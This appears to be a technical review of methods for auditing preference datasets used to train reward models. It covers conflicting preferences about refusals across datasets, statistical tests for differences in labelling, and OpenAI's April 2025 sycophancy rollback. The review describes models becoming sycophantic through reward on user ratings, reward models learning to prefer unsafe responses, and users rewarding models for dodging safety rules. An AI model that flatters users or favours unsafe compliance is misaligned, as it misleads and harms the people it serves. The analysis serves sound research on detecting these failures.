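The strongest preference in LMArena is against refusals. In HH-RLHF, annotators mildly preferred the response that refused a violent or illegal request. The 14-point change means that the refusal won about 57% of the time. If a developer pooled equal numbers of these pairs from both datasets, refusals would win about 46% of them. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the sources would learn to score refusals and other responses almost equally, which matches neither group's preference.

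The two numbers don't prove that the labelling rules differ, because each change in win rate is averaged over the prompts and responses in its dataset. Suppose all judges dislike refusals of harmless requests and like refusals of dangerous ones. Refusing would then lower the win rate in a dataset of mostly harmless requests and raise it in one of mostly dangerous requests, even though the judges follow the same rule.

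Movva and colleagues' inspection of LMArena makes this explanation less likely. In the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the latter. The kind of request may still matter, because in all four LMArena examples in the paper the user asks for fiction, most of it sexual or grotesque, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. The same person might accept the fiction but reject help with a crime. Having both groups label the same pairs would settle the question.

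The original features are specific to each dataset because each has its own autoencoder. To compare datasets more directly, the researchers had a language model mark a shared set of 12 other features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, whereas PRISM annotators disliked it more than any of the other 11 features. None of the 12 isolates refusals of harmful requests, so the evidence that the datasets conflict over such refusals comes only from the separate analyses.

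### Checks on the features

Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same labels to see how much of the judges' behaviour the features capture. The features predicted labels with an average AUROC of 0.672, against 0.766 for the reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the datasets, they achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a large share given that only about four numbers are active per pair. They achieved 84% of the improvement of a model using the full embeddings, so most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder, when the embeddings replace the text.

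The two datasets in the refusal conflict differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. The features captured 93% of the reward model's signal on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some of the missing signal on HH-RLHF probably depends on the prompt, which WIMHF ignores. Adding combinations of prompt and response embeddings to the full-embedding model raised its AUROC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. An auditor who compared the two lists of features would have a nearly complete account of LMArena but only a partial one of HH-RLHF.

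Annotators' own explanations partly support the features. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the response pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 features that predicted preferences in five of the datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. These ratings show that the descriptions are clear and seem worth following up, but people can find a description convincing even when it has no predictive value. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas had participants choose between films and then correct a model's written guesses about their tastes. In one version, participants preferred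 the summaries that used their corrections, although the corrections did not make the model's predictions more accurate.

In the strongest check, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Changes in accuracy on other subjects were within the margin of error.

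This shows that the feature picked out records with a large effect on training. A plain search for refusal phrases might have found many of the same records, so the gain is stronger evidence that relabelling them helps than that finding them requires an autoencoder. The new labels also reflect what the developer wants rather than what LMArena's users preferred, and the improved model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong.

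### Looking at records

After a test rejects the null hypothesis, an auditor can look for the source of the difference in individual records, groups of similar records, or named features. It helps to decide first which distribution to examine. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) sets out separate null hypotheses for whole records, inputs, outcomes, and outcomes given the inputs. When the responses in preference data are randomly ordered, the labels alone provide little information, so the auditor should compare the prompts and responses, and then the labels given those prompts and responses.

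The simplest search uses the classifier's predicted probabilities on held-out records. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that these probabilities show where two distributions differ. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting changes in data, recommends ranking records by probability after a significant result and showing the user the most extreme ones. If the probabilities are accurate and each source supplies the same number of records, a probability p corresponds to a density ratio of p/(1 − p), so a record with a 0.9 probability of being crowdsourced is nine times as likely under the crowdsourced distribution as under the synthetic one.

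The top of such a list shows whichever cue separates the sources best. As the formatting ablations on web text suggest, that may be line breaks. An auditor who cares about the labelling rule can instead score every record twice, once with its real label and once with the label reversed. This is a proposal that follows from Bayes' rule, not an established procedure. Let x be the prompt and responses, and let f(x, y) be the classifier's logit in favour of source 1 over source 0 for a record with label y. The probability of x itself appears in both scores and cancels when the auditor subtracts them:

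$$f(x,A)-f(x,B)=\log\frac{P_1(A\mid x)}{P_1(B\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_0(A\mid x)}{P_0(B\mid x)}$$

The right-hand side compares only the two labelling rules. Ranking records by the size of this difference identifies the pairs on which the sources' judges should disagree most. The ranking works poorly if the responses alone reveal the source, because the classifier can then predict the source with little use of the label.

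### Testing groups of similar records

A ranked list helps the auditor form hypotheses but doesn't show whether a pattern is real. To check, the auditor can test groups of records separately. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* describes a procedure for testing chosen points in the data. A model estimates the probability that a record at each point comes from each source, and the auditor compares this with the source's overall share. A permutation test then shows how large a gap chance would produce. The paper applies this to galaxies with high and low rates of star formation and maps the combinations of shape measurements that are more common in one group. In an audit, the points could be typical questions about medicine, cooking or law.

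*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* adds an initial test on all the data and searches for local differences only if the overall difference is moderate. In its simulated examples, classifier accuracy was 49.9% with no difference, 53.1% with a local difference and 64.9% with a difference too broad to localize. The search averages the classifier's probabilities over each record's nearest neighbours and flags neighbourhoods where the average is far from one half. If different models wrote the responses in two preference datasets, a classifier may be right 99% of the time and the search would flag almost every neighbourhood, so the auditor needs to match the generating models first.

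Testing groups separately can also require less data, because an overall test dilutes a difference confined to one group. Suppose two datasets differ only in pairs where one response refuses, and these pairs make up 10% of each dataset. Refusals win 34.5% of them in one dataset and 57% in the other, as in the LMArena and HH-RLHF figures. The total variation distance is 0.225 within those pairs but only 0.0225 over all records, so no classifier can tell the full datasets apart with more than 51.1% accuracy. Detecting the difference with the usual 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate takes about 12,200 held-out records, by the power formula. A test on the refusal pairs alone needs about 120 pairs, which takes about 1,200 held-out records to find.

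An auditor who doesn't know which group to test needs more records. With 20 equally plausible groups, the auditor can divide the 5% false-alarm rate by 20, which raises the requirement to about 260 refusal pairs, or 2,600 records. That is still far fewer than 12,200. But the auditor must define the groups without using the test records, or the search will tend to pick groups that differ by chance.

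Rare groups remain hard for any method because they contain few records. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) reports that a local test had more power than global ones when two outcome rules differed only in a rarely sampled part of the data. Its examples are simulated and use a numerical outcome rather than a preference, but the result agrees with the calculation above.

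### Testing named features

To find out which tastes differ, the auditor can let a feature's effect depend on the source. Movva and colleagues used such a regression to compare demographic groups within Community Alignment. The version below replaces the groups with two datasets, and also lets the effect of length and any preference for the response shown first differ between them:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma\big((\alpha+\kappa s)+(\beta_j+\delta_j s)\,z_j+(\gamma+\eta s)\,\ell\big)$$

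The variable s is 0 for records from one source and 1 for records from the other. The feature's effect is βⱼ in the first source and βⱼ + δⱼ in the second, so δⱼ measures how much the judges' tastes differ for that feature. Without the term ηs, a difference in how much the judges like length could show up in δⱼ for a feature correlated with length.

Suppose one refusal feature had the effects reported for LMArena and HH-RLHF, with z equal to 1 when response A refuses and −1 when response B does. Then βⱼ would be about −0.64 and δⱼ about 0.92. The effect in HH-RLHF would be their sum, 0.28, which reverses the preference. The feature must mean the same thing in both datasets, so the auditor should train one autoencoder on the pooled pairs or have a model label both datasets with the same list of features.

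The auditor uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether δⱼ is distinguishable from zero, fitting the regression with and without δⱼ and doubling the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of fit. For one feature at a 5% false-alarm rate, the result must exceed 3.84. With 32 independent features and no real differences, that threshold would produce at least one false alarm 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues use, divides the 5% by the number of tests and raises the threshold to about 10.0. If missing a real difference is worse than following up a false one, the auditor can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

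Comparing the lists of significant features from separate regressions on each dataset isn't enough to show that the judges' tastes differ, because larger datasets make small effects significant. A feature could appear on one list and not the other even if their tastes were identical. Movva and colleagues found that 29 of 31 features predicted preferences in Community Alignment, their largest dataset, compared with 7 of 22 on LMArena.

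The likelihood-ratio test also assumes independent records, but records from the same annotator are related because annotators have different preferences. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists had an average effect of −0.37 on the regression's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, and an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose. If two datasets each had 20 annotators from this population, their average effects would typically differ by about 0.13, however many records each person labelled. The auditor therefore needs to treat each annotator's records as a group, as in the permutation tests described earlier.

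*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies the change in win rate to human and AI judges. Some of its 18 features with high-fidelity descriptions had significantly different effects on the two kinds of judge. People and AI judges agreed about 70% of the time on a combined dataset, but only about 30% of the time on posts from Reddit's academic and legal advice forums. Reddit users tended to rate bot replies highly when they pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured such replies. Agreement of 30% is well below the 50% expected by chance, so reversing the AI's verdicts would have predicted the users' votes better. An auditor who gets such a result should rule out swapped labels before concluding that the users and the AI have opposite preferences.

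A feature's effect may differ between sources only for some prompts. When a model's performance changes between settings, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests subgroups separately for changes in the inputs and in the outcomes given the inputs, then identifies which features account for a change. The same order suits preference data, where a refusal might matter to both groups of judges on medical questions but to only one group on requests for fiction.

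### Another way to put differences into words

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also describe differences between datasets without using labels. They pass every text through a large language model and apply an autoencoder already trained on that model's internal activity. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, most of which already have descriptions. They count how often each feature appears in each dataset and subtract one frequency from the other. A language model then summarizes the features with the largest differences, and a second model checks the summaries against the texts.

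Using the same features for every dataset allows direct comparison, whereas WIMHF's separate autoencoders require an extra step. Jiang and colleagues tested the features on film descriptions grouped by genre and responses grouped by tone, where they knew the true differences. The top features scored 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1 for similarity to the correct answer. Methods that had a language model read the texts and propose differences used two to eight times as many tokens. The feature frequencies describe only what the texts contain, so an auditor could use them to compare the prompts or responses of two preference datasets but would still need a regression like WIMHF's to find differences in the labelling rule.

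*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder method with an improved pipeline in which a language model reads pairs of responses, notes differences and groups them. The two performed about equally well on new data. For two versions of a Gemini model, the language-model pipeline produced the description "uses tables" for one version, while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters. The second description is less informative about what readers see, but it identifies exactly which characters to remove in a formatting check.

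Kempf and colleagues also distinguished how often a described behaviour appears from how reliably it identifies the right source when it does. A single frequency gap mixes the two. In one test case, a model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" identified this model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. A ranking by frequency alone could easily put this description below a common but trivial difference in layout.

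*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis and colleagues (2025), is the closest alternative to WIMHF for explaining preferences within one dataset. It condenses the labels into written principles and tests how well a language model can reconstruct the labels from them. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 features per method, 43 of WIMHF's and 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's significantly predicted preferences. Inverse Constitutional AI did not detect LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses. However, 21 of its principles stayed significant in a joint regression with WIMHF's features, so WIMHF's features did not capture everything that predicted preferences.

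### What a list of features can leave out

A feature can predict a judge's choices without causing them. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair that Movva and colleagues examined, the user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. The annotators were probably penalizing an irrelevant answer rather than objecting to sustainability. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize sustainability in general, including in answers to people who ask about it.

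Responses usually differ in many ways, and the labels alone can't show which difference caused the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Small classes are a more plausible reason than alphabetical order, but a standard preference model has no basis for favoring that explanation. Controlling for length removes one alternative explanation. Movva and colleagues removed another when they checked that LMArena users' preference for sexual content persisted after controlling for refusals. Every other correlated feature remains a possible cause. An experiment could help, for example by adding a single feature to a response, or removing one, and collecting new labels.

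An auditor also has to choose the number of features. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues obtained 24 distinct, well-described features when they set the number to 32, and 72 when they set it to 128. Across the datasets, the larger number didn't improve predictions of the labels on average, but the shorter list could still omit a rare difference between two groups of judges. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured coverage more directly by having a language model name 15 dimensions on which chatbot responses vary, such as conciseness and emotional resonance. These captured 6.2% of the variation in the responses' embeddings, while the best 15 unnamed dimensions would capture about 43%. Much of that variation may be irrelevant to judges, but an auditor can't assume so.

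Kempf and colleagues tested their methods on a known difference by comparing a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female with the original model. Neither method detected the assumption. Both found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers, which was a real difference but only a side effect of the training. An auditor who stopped there would have missed what the model was trained to do. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the responses, partly because few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to express it.

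As a partial safeguard, the auditor can check how much of the detected difference the named features explain. The auditor trains a second classifier to identify the source from the features and the label alone, and compares its accuracy with that of the classifier trained on whole records. If, for example, the full classifier were right 58% of the time and the feature classifier 53%, the named features would account for three of the eight points above chance, and the auditor should keep looking for what explains the other five.

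## User feedback in OpenAI's April 2025 sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An audit of preference data is meant to examine this kind of mixture of deployment feedback and other reward signals.

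### From release to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. According to the second, offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

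The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the resulting model then looks like an improvement in a test based on their ratings.

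### OpenAI's explanation and other people's

OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account described several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

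OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment in either account that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed. Using ratings was not new, since OpenAI mentions them in the first account as a regular part of how it shapes its models.

Outside descriptions are often simpler than OpenAI's own. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a paper on how sycophantic models mislead novices, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new thumbs signal, and leaves out the other changes. In a New York Times article, carried by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile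 with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged the problem, unless the discussion stayed outside the formal review.

### Few ratings, and not a random few

Annotators label every pair assigned to them, whereas ChatGPT users rate single responses, and only when they choose to.

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend on what counts as feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which 38,992 contained feedback. *WildReward* (2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also counted rephrased requests as negative feedback, and found feedback in more than half of users' messages late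 in a conversation.

The prompts that lead to praise aren't typical either. In both chat collections that Liu and colleagues studied, they were slightly more toxic than random prompts, and users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests. In the LMArena logs, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules. In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that led to praise were the best written on average.

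To see what such selection does to ratings, let q be the share of responses that satisfy users, and let r₊ and r₋ be the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. If satisfied users always click thumbs-up and dissatisfied users thumbs-down, then

$$P(\text{up}\mid\text{rated})=\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_++(1-q)\,r_-}$$

In a hypothetical example, 80% of responses satisfy users, but satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%. Only 29% of the ratings are therefore positive. The same counts would arise if 29% of responses satisfied users and both groups rated 2.8% of the time, so collecting more ratings can't show which case is true.

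In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this problem on UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4's scores as users' real opinions. The plain average of the simulated ratings missed the true satisfaction rate by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that started with rough information about response rates came within 4 to 13 points, while models without it missed by 22 to 33. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can get this information from their feedback counts. But the counts depend on both response rates and quality, as the example shows, so asking a random sample of users for ratings would be safer.

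A reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, which is a less demanding goal. Rewriting the formula as log-odds shows when selection interferes with it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{up}\mid\text{rated})}{P(\text{down}\mid\text{rated})}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

If the last term is the same for every response, ratings understate quality but leave the ranking intact. But a response can change how likely people are to rate it. Suppose a response correcting the user satisfies 80% of people and a flattering one satisfies 70%. Dissatisfied users rate either response 10% of the time, but satisfied users rate the correction 1% of the time and the flattery 3%. Then 29% of the correction's ratings are positive, compared with 41% of the flattery's, even though the correction satisfied more people.

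Something similar may have happened with heart reactions on Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. A farewell gives a contented user an occasion to react, even if the answer was no better than usual.

### One response or two

Single ratings also don't control for the prompt the way pairs do. A model trained on them can predict approval from the kind of conversation, because users rate some kinds more generously than others. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted hearts with an AUROC of 0.85, and some of that accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the response.

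The single-response format alone reduces reward model accuracy surprisingly little. Han and colleagues took pairs from the Anthropic Helpful dataset, kept one response from each at random and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response in held-out pairs than one trained on whole pairs. The gap was marginal with more than 100,000 examples. But each label came from an annotator who had compared two responses, and the response to keep was picked at random, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of users choosing what to rate.

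### Giving users and annotators the same material

Users' thumbs ratings and annotators' preference pairs differ in format, so comparing the two groups' tastes again requires both to judge the same material. Two designs seem workable, though both are proposals.

An auditor can draw rated responses from the deployment logs, hide the ratings and ask annotators to give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Every response then has a label from both a user and an annotator, so McNemar's test can compare the two sets of labels. A lower share of thumbs-up among users would mean little, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating. The auditor can learn more by checking whether the gap between users and annotators changes when a response agrees with the user. Even then, agreement may affect which users leave a rating as well as which users are satisfied.

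The other design deals with selection more directly by asking randomly chosen users, within the product, which of two responses is better and having annotators compare the same pairs. Users can still ignore the question, so the auditor should record how often they do and in which conversations. *Users as Annotators* (2025) warns that such comparisons lack quality control and proposes estimating each user's attentiveness to filter the data. Filtering only the users' labels can itself create a difference between the sources.

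Annotators also need to see what the user saw, including earlier messages and any stored profile that affected the response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An auditor who generated new responses without the profiles would be studying less agreeable text than the text users rated.

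If new labels are impossible to collect, the conditional tests of Lee and colleagues can still be used. But they need overlapping inputs, and annotators may never have judged anything like the role-play and companionship chats that users bring to a product. Excluding those chats would make the test valid for the rest, but it would also remove the kind of emotional conversation in which Han and colleagues saw the largest rise in hearts.

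### What a test could have told OpenAI

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a two-sample test, but one would almost certainly have found a difference. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each sent one message a week and users rated 0.1% of those messages, there would be 500,000 ratings a week, far more than the roughly 15,500 held-out records that are enough to detect a classifier accuracy of 51%. With matched material, a follow-up analysis of features might also have shown that users favoured agreement more than annotators did.

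That finding would not have shown that training on the ratings produces flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what else matters. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it before training on the reward. Their result implies that a small amount of training changes this probability by about

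$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here β is the strength of training, and the terms in brackets are the average rewards for the model's agreeing and correcting responses. Sycophancy increases if agreeing responses earn more on average. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief initially, p is close to zero and training has little to amplify. Under stronger training, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh the averages.

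The reward in this formula is the total from all signals. Suppose the main reward scores corrections half a point higher than agreement, and a thumbs-based reward scores agreement one point higher than corrections. If the developer adds the thumbs reward with weight w, the total favors agreement by w − 0.5. Sycophancy falls at a weight of 0.3 and rises at 0.6, although the preference data are the same and a two-sample test would give the same result. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism fits OpenAI's explanation that the main signal had lost influence.

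An auditor who finds a difference in preference for agreement should therefore use the combined reward to score responses that agree with the user and responses that correct them, and measure sycophancy in a model trained on that reward. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

Meta's experiment shows how hard it is to predict what training will amplify. Han and colleagues gave the heart-based reward a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Hearts rose by 28% in a live test, while the average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. The model became more cheerful, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn. When the heart-based reward had a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7%, and the team saw no repeated goodbyes.

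### Measurements since the incident

Later studies have measured parts of the gap between users and annotators, but none of the studies below had both groups judge the same responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to rate how strongly each response in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

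| Dataset | All pairs | Low stakes | High stakes | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +12.5 | +2.9 | +3.4 |
| LMArena (platform users) | +8.6 | +7.8 | +16.3 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (recruited annotators) | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −2.3 |

Overall, the crowdworkers favoured validation slightly more than LMArena's users did, so users do not consistently favour agreement more than annotators do. LMArena's users favoured it more when the stakes were high or the user's moral claim was invalid, which is where validation does the most harm. The three datasets contain different prompts and responses, so some of these gaps may not come from the judges. LMArena's users also compare anonymous models side by side, whereas ChatGPT's users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down during a private conversation.

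Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. But ratings were well below average when users had already acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret, so the meaning of a rating can depend on when the user gives it.

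The same researchers tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the model to select the best. Its choices barely changed the rate of disempowering responses, so it didn't show the strong preference that the thumbs data suggest. The prompts and the form of judgement differed from those in the thumbs data, so this contrast is only suggestive and doesn't measure a difference in labelling rules.

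Annotators can also miss the same problems that users miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked lay raters and clinically trained raters to assess GPT-5.6's replies to people in distress. When both clinical raters agreed that a reply endorsed the person's own interpretation of events, the majority of lay raters noticed only 60% of the time. Lay raters also found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those in the role of a therapist, although the "friend" replies endorsed people's interpretations more and questioned them less. Even if an auditor found no difference between users and annotators like these, both groups might be rewarding the same flattery.

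## Reward models moved from one preference dataset to another

A developer who learns that two preference datasets differ also needs to know whether the difference will make training worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should catch changes in the data that substantially worsen a model's performance and ignore the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful change as one that raises a model's error above its usual level by more than an agreed tolerance. Three studies from 2026 trained models on one preference dataset and tested them on another. None ran a two-sample test on the same datasets, so they give only indirect evidence on whether the accuracy of the test's classifier predicts how much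 performance will drop.

### Large harmless differences and small harmful ones

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on records from distribution P and then uses it on records from distribution Q. Let M be the set of records that the model gets wrong by giving the rejected response the higher score. Its accuracy is 1 − P(M) on the first distribution and 1 − Q(M) on the second, so the move costs

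$$\text{loss in accuracy}=Q(M)-P(M)$$

Total variation distance is the largest such gap over all possible events. A source classifier searches for the event with that gap, while the loss depends only on M. The loss therefore can't exceed the distance, but it can be much smaller or even negative.

In the earlier example of opposite tastes in length, the accuracy of a reward model that learns "shorter is better" drops from 80% to 20%, a loss equal to the full distance of 0.6. In the stray line break example, the distance is 1, but a reward model that ignores line breaks loses no accuracy.

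Random labelling errors are a more realistic example of a large difference that does little harm. Suppose judges prefer response A with probability p, and an error flips each label with probability η. The recorded probability is then

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2\eta)\,(p-\tfrac12)$$

If η is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, so the better response in every pair stays the same. With 30% of labels flipped and judges who otherwise always agree, the distance is 0.3. A classifier could be right 65% of the time, and an auditor could detect the difference with about 67 held-out records. But a reward model with enough data would still learn the same ranking.

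Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in several preference datasets and found that reward models were fairly robust to the flips, especially on UltraFeedback. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, though the fit was slightly looser.

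The errors do pull scores together. After 30% of labels flip, a pair that judges split 90:10 looks like a 66:34 split, and the score difference that fits the split falls from 2.2 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues saw this loss of confidence in their models. The ranking doesn't change, but if a developer adds several rewards together, the noisy one will count for less.

A small difference between datasets can do more harm than a large one. Suppose two datasets match except in the 2% of pairs where one response helps with a dangerous request. Judges always choose the refusal in the first dataset and the dangerous answer in the second. The total variation distance between the datasets is 0.02, so no classifier can tell them apart with more than 51% accuracy, and an auditor needs about 15,500 held-out records to detect the difference. A reward model trained on the second dataset could rank every one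 of these pairs incorrectly and lose only two points of overall accuracy on the first. Such a narrow effect is realistic, since the 1,000 LMArena labels that Movva and colleagues swapped changed a reward model's accuracy mainly on safety questions. A developer should therefore measure the loss separately on each kind of prompt that matters.

False alarms over harmless differences are common. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied 14 changes in data for models that make predictions from tables. They counted a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. A test based on MMD, the kernel method described earlier, raised an alarm every time for five of the seven harmless changes. In one of the five, which involved predicting incomes, accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues explain that accuracy depends only on how much probability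 moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. Their own method, which unlike the MMD test takes the model into account, raised fewer alarms overall but still raised false alarms almost every time on two of the harmless changes.

### Distances that take the model into account

A test can avoid flagging harmless differences by measuring how the data affects a model. *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy* (2023) trains one model on the pooled data and compares its error on the two datasets. A stray line break would not trigger this test if it doesn't affect the model's predictions. But the test would also miss the opposite length preferences, because the pooled labels favour short responses exactly half the time. The model would learn no length preference and do equally badly on both datasets.

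An older measure, H-divergence, checks whether the best achievable loss is higher on the pooled data than on the separate datasets. In the length example, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69 for the pooled data and 0.50 for each dataset alone, so H-divergence would detect the conflict. However, in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, it also flagged every harmless change at least 68% of the time.

*Failing Loudly* suggests a more direct check, in which the auditor collects trusted labels for the records that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new dataset, then measures the existing model's accuracy on them. Even if the classifier relies on a trivial cue that every new record has, the test is still fair because these records are close to a random sample of the new data.

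Theory also links a classifier's accuracy to a model's error, but only under an assumption that preference data often break. *Adversarial adaptive 1-D convolutional neural networks for bearing fault diagnosis* (2018) applies a well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues to faults in machines:

$$e_Q(h)\le e_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda$$

Here e is the error of a model h on each distribution, and d is a distance between the inputs, which a classifier can estimate. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single model for both distributions, and users of the bound usually assume it is negligible. In the length example, the prompts and responses match, so d is zero. But any rule that is right 80% of the time on one dataset is wrong 80% of the time on the other, so λ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. A classifier that receives only prompts and responses can't predict the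 loss when the judges disagree.

### Reward margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that affect how well a reward model learns to rank a given set of test responses. The first is the reward margin, which is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. An error of 1 in the estimated margin can reverse the order of the two responses if the true margin is 0.5, but not if it is 2.

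The second property, connectivity, measures whether the training pairs cover the distinctions that the test pairs depend on. Take two possible reward models, f and g, and write Δf and Δg for their margins on a pair. Connectivity compares how much the two models disagree on the training pairs and on the test pairs, for whichever f and g make the ratio smallest:

$$C(P,Q)=\inf_{f,\,g}\;\frac{E_P\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{E_Q\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

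If C is close to zero, two reward models can rank nearly all the training pairs the same way and still rank the test responses differently, and the training data can't show which ranking is right.

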